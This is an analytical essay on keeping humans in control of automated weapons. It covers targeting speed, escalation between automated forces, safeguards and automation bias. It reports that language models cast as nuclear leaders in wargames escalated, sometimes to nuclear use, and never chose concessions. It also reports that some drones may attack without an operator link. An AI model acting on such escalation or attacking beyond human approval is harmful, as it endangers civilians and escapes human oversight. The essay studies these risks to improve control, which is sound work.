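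Such tools do save a lot of labour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds while people keep the final decision.

The effect on that final decision depends on what the staff do with the saved time. They could check each target more carefully or process more targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), in a passage quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, describes a goal of helping a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person taking those decisions in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided them equally and each decided alone, they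 would have 72 seconds per decision, hardly more than the battery's crew have against a cruise missile. Not all of the decisions need be attacks, and some may be trivial, but the plan itself would leave people about as little time as an incoming missile does.

More time would not prevent every error. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two American Rangers were wounded. He uses the episode to argue against letting machines make such decisions, though it also shows that a person can give consent and be wrong. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped. Such software would use machine speed to give a person better reason to refuse,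 while leaving the decision with him.

### When automated systems face each other

Planners can treat a missile's speed as fixed when they work out how long a person has to decide whether to shoot it down. But when two automated forces face each other, the time each side has depends on how fast the other reacts. For example, one side's drone moves closer to a border, the other side's radar system classifies this as preparation for an attack and readies its launchers, and the first side's software classifies the readied launchers as a threat and fires. If each reaction takes 20 seconds, the two sides can make ten moves between them in 200 seconds. Every move may follow rules that commanders approved, even though neither side chose to start a war.

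*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to a flash crash, in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse within minutes, as they did on the American stock market in 2010. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls the same worry "flash wars". The comparison explains the mechanism well but is less useful for estimating the risk. Launchers run out of missiles, whereas traders submit thousands of orders a second to a shared market. But no one can halt both sides of a war the way an exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

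There is little direct evidence. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which makes a safety setting part of the threat. The researchers judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. A single wargame can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen.

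More recent experiments have cast large language models as leaders or advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the heads of rival nuclear powers across 21 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and aggressive in games with one. The median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer.

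These results fit the fear that deadlines encourage escalation, but they don't establish it. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stories differed as well as the time limits, and Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about 850 with or without a deadline. All three models are also well behind current ones. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the leading role. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who only has time to ask such a model once cannot know whether a second request would produce different advice.

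Both experiments are more relevant to a headquarters whose staff ask an AI for options because the other side is moving fast than to a missile battery, since neither tested a battery's control software. The same pressure could reach nuclear forces, where a president may have only minutes to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a state that fears losing a conventional war too quickly may plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates in advance to use them. He also finds the opposite argument plausible, since militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them. There is not yet enough evidence to choose between the two arguments. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

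### Ways to buy time

In the budget formula, the most direct way to gain time is to detect the missile earlier. To give the operator 15 seconds against the missile at 850 m/s, the battery would have to detect it at about 40 km instead of 25 km, perhaps with a radar on higher ground or in an aircraft.

Faster machine steps help as well. If the designer cut them from 20 seconds to 10, the operator would have 64 seconds against the slower missile and about 7 against the faster one. Horowitz makes the same point about nuclear warning, where faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for a leader to think. Automation can give a person more time to decide, provided the organisation doesn't use the time saved to speed up operations.

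A crew can also start with reversible steps, such as turning a second sensor towards the track, calling the aircraft by radio or preparing a launcher. They need to know exactly which step is the last one they can reverse. After Patriot's first mistaken engagement in 2003, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused one of them to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and destroyed an American F-18 in the area.

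Shelter reduces the deaths if the crew doesn't fire at a real missile. If a siren and nearby bunkers cut the expected deaths at the base from 40 to 10, the firing threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.95, and the crew can hold fire on more doubtful tracks. People at the base would have to move quickly, because the slower missile arrives 100 seconds after the radar first detects it and the faster one after 29 seconds.

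If the battery fires at the slower missile as soon as the machine steps are complete, the first interceptor meets it after about 39 seconds. If it misses, the crew has roughly 35 seconds until the last useful launch to fire a second. A separate short-range weapon could allow the crew to wait longer before the first shot. The Carney's captain described using his ship's five-inch gun in a layered defence, partly to save missiles.

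Finally, commanders can make part of the decision before an attack begins. The battery's commander might allow automatic fire only at tracks faster than 485 m/s and require consent for slower ones, which give the operator at least 15 seconds to decide. Firing at an airliner would then always require consent, unless the radar got its speed wrong. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, which left its crews little scope for such a rule. The commander could also ask the civil authorities to close the air route while an attack is likely. A smaller share of the tracks labelled hostile would then be airliners, making it safer to rely on a veto. Any permission for automatic fire based on the closure should expire before the route reopens, because returning airliners would otherwise fly past a battery still set for a closed route.

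## Choosing the points at which a person decides

A commander who permits automatic fire only at very fast tracks makes part of the firing decision hours before any missile appears. People can make other parts when software proposes a target, when an analyst identifies the target, when the crew arm the weapon, or after launch. They can catch different errors at each point, so most designs need several control points.

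The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains much of the official American advice on choosing these points. It covers unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, but most of its reasoning also applies to a missile launcher.

### Limits set before launch

A commander can limit the types of target a weapon may attack, the area and period in which it may attack them, and the number of attacks. These limits don't delay the attack, and they also limit the harm from failures that nobody predicted. If a drone may attack only inside a patch of desert 5 km across, a software error should not lead it to attack a town 20 km away.

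Some limits protect better than others against a wrong identification. A limit on target type usually depends on the same software that identifies the target, so a drone restricted to tanks will still attack a tractor that its software labels as a tank. Limits on area and time do not depend on that label. A time limit needs only a working clock, but an area limit depends on navigation, and an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can shift the boundary without the crew noticing.

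Limits also go out of date. An area that was empty at dawn may contain a column of refugees by noon, when the officers who drew the boundary have gone off shift. Tight limits cause missed engagements too, because the system won't attack an enemy launcher just outside the boundary.

Engineers can enforce limits on an AI with what the Department of Defense calls a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or a simple program reviews what the AI plans to do and can block it. A program with fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the AI it restrains.

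### Nomination, identification and approval

At nomination, an analyst decides whether an object flagged by the software should go forward as a possible target. This may take only a few seconds per object, and it removes obvious errors, such as a burnt-out tank. But the analyst never sees what the software failed to flag, so nomination does little to prevent missed engagements. An officer who receives the list later may also take every entry for a confirmed target when the analyst meant only that it was worth a closer look.

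Identification is the best point to catch a wrong label, because there may still be time to check with another sensor. This check can take minutes, or hours if a drone has to watch a building until people come out. A second analyst who studies the same image under the same label is a weak check. The information may also be out of date. A building correctly identified as a barracks may have housed families since the soldiers left. The Department of Defense suggests time-stamping the sensor data used in target selection, which would at least let the analyst see how old the evidence is.

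The person who approves the attack can consider whether it is still necessary, how many civilians are nearby and what has changed since the target was identified. A missile crew may do this in seconds, while the staff for a planned strike may take hours.

Operators can misunderstand what counts as approval. The Department of Defense recommends that weapons fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity", which can be software, under criteria that an operator has set or verified. In one of the department's examples, launching the vehicle counts as permission to fire, and in another the person gives consent after launch. An operator who sends an armed drone to look for targets may therefore expect another request before it attacks, even though its settings count the launch as permission to fire. Separate commands for "search" and "attack" would prevent this confusion.

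### Arming, aborting and pausing

A physical arming step keeps power away from the firing circuit until someone deliberately connects it. The Department of Defense recommends making that connection as late as possible. It also recommends that a weapon fire only after two separate messages, one to arm and one to fire, each produced by its own action. Both messages should not come from the vehicle that carries the weapon, and each should contain that weapon's identifier. The department's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, which the current guide replaced, had a similar rule that used "shall" instead of "should", though both documents are only advisory.

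Requiring a crew to arm a weapon before firing guards against accidents such as a short circuit, an elbow on a button or a training message that reaches a live launcher. It can also stop a false radar image from triggering a launch automatically, but a crew who believe the image will arm the weapon and fire. Arming may take only a second or two, but a crew who expect an attack are tempted to arm early and leave the weapon armed. They can also misunderstand what the safe setting protects against, as happened with Patriot's launcher standby in 2003.

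An operator who can abort a weapon in flight can act on information that arrives after launch. This option doesn't delay the first shot, but it requires a working link, enough remaining flight time and somewhere safe for the wreckage to fall. Some weapons have no link after launch. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that would use computer vision to search for its target in airspace where communications are jammed, and that nobody could override once it was launched.

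The Department of Defense recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that one fault cannot disable both. For a group of drones, the operator also needs a way to stop each drone separately in case one does not respond to the group command. The crew need to know what the abort stops, because a command that ends an attack may leave the drone flying and armed.

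The last control point is the pause before the next attack, which limits a runaway failure but leaves less time to fire. The pause may not help if the crew assesses the result of the first attack with the same sensor that caused the error. If a false track stays on the screen after the first shot, the crew may conclude that the interceptor missed and fire again.

### Which part of the decision the machine makes

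Placing a person at the trigger does not settle how much of the decision that person makes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to describe the division. They separate four kinds of work, and a designer can automate each to a different degree:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. deciding what to do
4. carrying out the action

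Earlier researchers had mostly used a single scale of automation. Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version in 1978, with ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. At one level the computer acts if a person approves (consent), and at the next it gives the person a limited time to object (a veto). In 2000 Sheridan remarked with some concern that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. A single scale cannot distinguish a weapon that aims itself after a person finds the target from one that a person aims after software finds the target.

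Suppose the crew of the invented battery must press a button for every launch, but the radar gathers information, the software labels tracks and the screen recommends shots automatically. If the crew nearly always follow the recommendations and never examine tracks labelled as airliners, changing the software would affect which aircraft they shoot at far more than changing the crew would. The automated analysis then controls the weapon, although a person fires every missile.

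Manual firing also guards better against false alarms than against missed attacks. The crew can refuse to fire at an airliner that the software has labelled as an attacker. But if the software labels an attacker as an airliner, the crew receive no request for approval. To catch that error, they need a control point at the analysis stage, such as a display of the tracks that almost met the threshold for being labelled as attackers.

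Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge each choice first by how it affects the people involved, including their workload and awareness, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last stage to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this partial automation than under full automation, and they made larger tracking errors when working manually than under either form of automation. The result suggests that people stay more alert when they have a real task, but it doesn't show that a pilot would notice if the computer identified the wrong target.

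### Comparing the main designs

Designers also have to choose how people give permission. The five common arrangements suit different hazards.

| Design | Suits a hazard that could kill many people when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to each shot | The crew have time to check every target | Too slow against many attackers |
| Consent to a group | The members stay together, well away from civilians | One wrong approval covers them all |
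| Veto | Time is short, and missed attackers would cost more lives than mistaken shots | Silence leads to an attack |
| Two-person approval | One attack could kill very many people and can wait | Both people may share an error |
| Automatic fire at a narrow class | Nobody has time to intervene, and no civilian object shares the defining feature | A false reading can imitate that feature |

Approving a group of targets together saves the most time when they are hard to confuse with anything else, such as a flotilla of warships on the open ocean. It is dangerous when software has selected a list of 50 buildings by one rule, because an error in that rule may affect many of them. A commander could approve such buildings individually, or at least check a sample before approving the rest.

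The case for a veto depends on the balance between mistaken and missed engagements, worked out in the previous section. If the crew know neither rate, requiring consent is the safer default near an air route.

Two-person approval requires two people to agree separately before an attack. In a Department of Defense example, a weapon's operator mistakenly asks for permission to fire at friendly forces, and a commander who has correctly identified them refuses. The second person can also stop a colleague who acts maliciously or in a panic.

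The benefit depends on what the two people can see. In the earlier fault tree, the battery shot down about 11 stray airliners in 10,000 when one operator relied on the same radar track as the software. Add a second operator who also misses one error in ten:

- If both use that radar track, the rate falls only to about 10.1 in 10,000, because a false track still deceives both.
- If the second uses air traffic control's data, the rate falls to about 1.1 in 10,000.

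These figures assume that the operators' own mistakes are independent, which is optimistic if one commands the other. Requiring a second approval also makes the crew more likely to refuse a correct shot. If each operator wrongly refuses to fire on 5% of real attackers, the pair will refuse nearly 10%. Two approvals also take longer than one, especially if the second person starts only after the first has finished.

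Targets for automatic fire should be defined by a feature that civilians cannot share, such as a speed no airliner can reach. "Hostile aircraft" would be a poor definition because the software has to infer hostility. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against urgent or saturation attacks, provided they select equipment rather than people as targets. Because this exemption depends on the weapon's role and intended targets, a battery in the desert and one beside a busy air route could both qualify, although a mistake by the second might kill 180 passengers.

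### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Designers must decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses its link to the operator. The Department of Defense recommends that the weapon enter a preset safe state after a fixed period without contact, and that the control station alert the operator immediately. Which state is safe depends on the situation. In one of the department's examples, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, and its preset response was to spin until it ran out of fuel.

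The weapon can return, wait, self-destruct or continue.

If a drone loses its link to the operator, returning preserves a reusable drone but may bring an armed weapon back over friendly troops or through civilian airspace. The drone may also lack the fuel to return, so the operator needs alternative landing sites. Waiting gives the link time to recover, but the drone uses up fuel and the approval gets older. Self-destruction prevents a later mistaken attack, but falling wreckage can kill people, and a failed attempt may leave unexploded ordnance, so the operator should choose a disposal area before the mission.

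If a weapon loses contact with its operator, continuing the attack is the option that an enemy can least easily stop by jamming. Continuing is easiest to justify when a person chose a single identifiable target moments earlier. The Department of Defense advises against letting a weapon that has unexpectedly lost contact choose targets that no operator had already selected. Even for targets an operator has selected, the approval should expire at a set time.

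Jamming is especially dangerous when the operator's role is to veto attacks, because the weapon can keep attacking after the operator has lost the ability to stop it. Designers should make such a weapon stop attacking if its link to the operator fails near civilians. The enemy could then use a jammer to protect military targets, which is a real drawback where few civilians are at risk.

Restoring a lost link can also be dangerous. A drone may have armed its weapon and received an order to fire just before the link failed, then turned for home. If the order is still stored, the drone might carry it out when contact returns. Engineers can prevent this by making each command expire after a short time.

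Weapons already in use illustrate the choices, though much of the public evidence comes from manufacturers or governments at war. After losing their data link, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could continue to pursue a target that a person had already chosen, according to Just Security.

Anduril's descriptions of its Altius drones are less consistent. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which suggests the operator can veto an attack, while its chief executive has said a human makes the final decision on every target. An Altius that loses contact might attack a new target if the first description is right, but should not if the second is. Both are the manufacturer's claims, so a buyer would have to test what the drone does under jamming.

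Russia's V2U appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, deployed by Russia in February 2025, that can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. This is one side's claim about its enemy's weapon. Even examining a captured drone might show what its software can do but not how Russian crews normally use it.

A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects that description and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

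### When the approved formation scatters

An approval can also fail because the target changes. Just Security describes a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. Suppose scouts saw ten tanks in one field 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. At 30 km/h, each tank could be 10 km away by then, so the search area would have grown from one field to about 314 square kilometres. It may contain tanks from other units, tanks whose crews are surrendering, and tractors that the software could mistake for tanks.

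The approval still holds if the drones can connect each vehicle to the original formation. If scout aircraft have kept all ten tanks in view, the tanks are still the vehicles that a person selected, even though they have moved apart. If the scout aircraft have lost them, the drones can only look for vehicles that resemble tanks, and choosing among those is a new selection.

The Department of Defense directive supports this distinction, since its term "specific target groups" excludes mere types of target. Limiting the search area doesn't solve the problem, because "any tank in this valley" still describes a type of target. The wording leaves some doubt, but on the best reading, the approval lapses once nobody can trace the vehicles back to the formation, and the drones must then stop or get further input. Just Security notes that if the drones attacked anyway and broke the law of war, it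 would be unclear whether the commander who gave the original approval was responsible.

A commander might object that he wanted those tanks destroyed wherever they went, and that requiring a second approval rewards the enemy for scattering and jamming. He has a good case if the tanks have merely spread out within the same field. If he wants the drones to hunt across a whole district, he can seek approval to use them as autonomous weapons, which at least makes clear that the drones will select the targets. Horowitz considers a similar possibility, in which future combat aircraft attack enemy bombers without a pilot choosing each one, and the commander who ordered the mission remains responsible.

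The commander can reduce the doubt by writing the conditions into the original approval. In an invented example, the approval expires after 25 minutes and covers at most ten vehicles within 1 km of their last reported position, provided that at least six are still together. If the drones cannot meet these conditions, they send back new images and wait for an answer. If the link has failed, they fly to a disposal area. Such limits may let some enemy tanks escape, but they also address a danger the Department of Defense identified in 2007: an unmanned system may attack a target that is no longer hostile, where a person would have noticed the change.

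### Control points for the battery

The hypothetical battery needs different control points for slow and fast missiles. A missile flying at 250 m/s leaves the crew about 54 seconds after the automated steps, so the designer can require their consent for every shot. One operator examines the radar track while a second checks data from air traffic control, and the launcher stays locked unless both consent.

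They should not always use the full 54 seconds. If the interceptor has an abort function, the crew can still stop it in flight, and if it misses they may be able to fire again. A slow approval leaves less time for both:

| Time taken to approve | Interceptor's flight time, when an abort is possible | Time left after interception to launch again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 s | 35 s |
| 20 s | 14 s | 19 s |
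| 40 s | 10 s | 4 s |
| 54 s | 6 s | 0 s |

A reasonable rule would be for the crew to approve clear cases within about 20 seconds and use the remaining time only for doubtful ones. They would then have 14 seconds to abort, less the time the interceptor needs to receive the command and destroy itself. They would have another 19 seconds to assess the result and approve a second launch.

The table may tempt operators to fire immediately and check the track while the interceptor is flying. They would then be able to veto the strike, but it would no longer require their consent. If the track were an airliner and the operators did nothing because they were still uncertain, the interceptor would hit it.

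Against the missile at 850 m/s, the crew would have only about seven seconds even if the designer cut the machine steps to 10 seconds. An operator might have time to veto if the separate transponder receiver sounded an alarm, but not to call air traffic control and discuss the answer.

Most human control over the fast missile therefore has to come before or after the launch. The commander could permit automatic fire at anything faster than 485 m/s for one hour at a time, preferably while the air route is closed. A simple program, separate from the classification software, would enforce those limits. The transponder receiver would also block the launcher automatically, since seven seconds is too little time to rely on the operator.

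After two automatic launches, the battery would stop until an operator renewed its permission. Because it launches one missile every 15 seconds, the operator would have to decide about every 30 seconds. With this limit, a runaway fault could kill at most 360 airline passengers before anyone renewed permission, compared with 1,080 in the earlier example. But if real missiles kept arriving and the operator renewed permission too late, one could get through and kill 40 people at the base.

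The designer also has to decide what happens if the battery loses its link to air traffic control. If the route is closed, the commander might let automatic fire continue until the hour expires. If it is open, automatic fire should switch off, because the crew have lost their independent source of information about airliners. The base would then have no defence against fast missiles until the link returned or the civil authorities closed the route.

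## Making sure the person can catch an error

The battery's crew must approve every shot at a slow missile, but this rule protects an airliner only if one of them notices that the software has mislabelled it. To notice, an operator needs information the software lacks, such as air traffic control's data, and the time and skill to interpret it. The operator also needs the authority to refuse the shot and confidence that they won't be punished for refusing.

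Engineers can supply the information and some of the time needed to catch an error, but authority and freedom from punishment depend on the organisation. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people treat judgement as an obligation or as friction. A headquarters that ranks reviewers by how many targets they approve per shift penalises refusal, even if no rule forbids it. Air-defence operators may also face more blame for wrongly holding fire than for wrongly firing. If an operator refuses to fire at a real missile, everyone on the base will know who made the decision, but an operator who fires at an airliner can at least point to the label on the screen.

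The article also describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out competing hypotheses and presents a single "best" target. An analyst who sees only "launcher, 88%" may never learn that the software ranked a lorry carrying water pipes second.

### Errors that people make with a good machine

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Much of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it alternated between low and high every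 ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. Divided attention therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, which is a concern for an operator who also has to answer the radio and manage the launchers.

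In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss an event because the machine did not announce it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. She gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right.

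| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score but made people much worse at the few events where it failed. That trade-off may be good when missing a gauge reading does little harm, but it is a poor one when the few failures are airliners shot down by mistake.

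The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors. Telling a crew that their software is imperfect may therefore achieve little if they get used to leaving the checking to it in their daily work.

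### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People who watch for rare events usually detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Researchers have observed this decline in vigilance in semi-automated train driving, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. Suppose the battery's software mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator checks 50 tracks a shift. The operator will encounter an error about once in 20 shifts, and on the other 19 a careless check will give the same result as a careful one.

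An operator who approves correct labels for months gets little practice at reading a track without one, so that skill fades. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. Some philosophers also fear "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard choices to software become worse at judging whether an attack is right. This is plausible, but it would take years to observe, and the experiments on AI advice last minutes or hours.

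An alarm can draw attention to a doubtful label, but if errors are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose the software mislabels 20 tracks in 10,000. An alarm sounds for 90% of the wrong labels and also, by mistake, for 5% of the right ones:

- true alarms: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- false alarms: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499

Only 18 of the 517 alarms, about 3.5%, indicate a real error, so an operator who ignored them all would be right more than 96% of the time. *Humans and Automation*, a paper on how people use and misuse machines, identifies false alarms as a common reason why operators neglect automation. Designers often cause the problem by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition it detects is.

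If the designer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the alarm caught 70% of the wrong labels, the operator would hear about 64 alarms, 14 of them real. The alarm would miss four more errors than before, but the operator might take it seriously.

### Experience with AI and reliance on it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer each. In most test rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

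People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, and more knowledge corrects this. But some people may have switched to the right answer, so these rates measure reliance on AI rather than error. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

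*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did on the same task as 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where looking carefully could reveal the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

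Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap in bias remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, although five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

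Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively trained and tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. But the adviser described this way was no more accurate, because chance decided whether its advice was right. A real crew could similarly misplace its trust because of a manufacturer's test report that doesn't cover the conditions the crew faces.

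### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also reject correct output, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes did this in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had identified correctly.

It is unclear how often people reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but they count any failure to switch answers after correct advice as aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The 44.4% therefore probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject.

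Better evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system in military use. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would kill many civilians. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limits.

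A reviewer who prefers human sources and distrusts AI in general might still approve the particular target that the AI got wrong. Reviewers may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching than they would be on the fortieth target of a night shift.

In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found neither bias nor aversion. They showed 81 officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a phone. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, apparently because the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves.

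These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested people under different conditions. Skitka's students were busy, had little at stake, and used an aid that was usually right. The Australian cadets had only one thing to look at and could see the weapon for themselves. The battery's operators are in a worse position than the cadets, because they cannot tell from a dot on a radar screen whether an aircraft is carrying passengers. A wartime crew may receive months of accurate advice before the first error, and none of these experiments tested that situation.

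### What a second reviewer adds

As with the battery's two operators, the value of a second reviewer depends on how many errors come from data both reviewers share. If each reviewer misses 10% of wrong targets and they err independently, only 1% get past both. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from shared bad data, such as an old photograph of a building, about 8% get past both.

More exactly, let *c* be the share of wrong targets for which shared data deceives everyone. The share that both reviewers miss is:

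*c* + (0.1 − *c*)² ÷ (1 − *c*)

| Misses due to shared data, of the 10 points | Both miss, per 1,000 wrong targets | Extra errors the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 27 | 73 |
| 5 | 53 | 47 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 |

In the last case a third reviewer would catch almost nothing more. A new photograph would do far more good.

People can also fail together because each relies on the other. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions as before. Crews missed an average of 1.85 events, or 31%. If the members of a pair had missed events independently at that rate, both would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. Skitka detected no advantage for the pairs over the students who worked alone. With 48 crews of each size, she might have failed to detect a small benefit, but probably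 not a drop from 31% to 10%.

The student co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a military reviewer may be more diligent. But even a second reviewer with independent data should answer before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reminders seem to achieve little. Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half of her crews, and it had no effect. Ordering students to verify did not clearly help either. Explaining the two kinds of error to them reduced errors of commission from 3.84 of six under normal training to 2.59, but made no difference to errors of omission. Even this group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but that does not rule out their reducing it.

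Practice on specific failures looks more promising than general warnings. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts became better at recognising fake images after training. They were not receiving advice from an AI, so the result supports only the narrower idea that people can learn to recognise a particular kind of error. The battery's crew could practise on recordings of airliners that the software mislabelled as attackers.

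Showing people the raw data is necessary for a real check, but it doesn't ensure one. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed wrong instructions, whereas the Australian cadets could hardly avoid seeing whether the stranger had a gun. The designer should therefore put the evidence where the operator must look at it before approving. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they make people verify the output. None of the experiments varied the age of the data, so they do not test the time stamps that the Department of Defense suggests.

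Asking for a person's judgement before showing the machine's answer keeps that answer from influencing the person's first judgement. It also leaves a record of what the person thought. Both aircraft-identification experiments used this order, but every participant judged first, so the results cannot show whether it helped. The cadets' low rate of bias is consistent with a benefit. The method takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it against correct advice. In the battery, an operator could classify the track during the 20 seconds that the machine steps take, so the first judgement need not use any of the 54 seconds that follow.

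Planted errors are false cases that supervisors mix into real work to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The method has some indirect support. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught more failures when a machine's reliability varied. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reports more automation bias when aids are constantly accurate. Seeing an error every few shifts might therefore keep operators checking.

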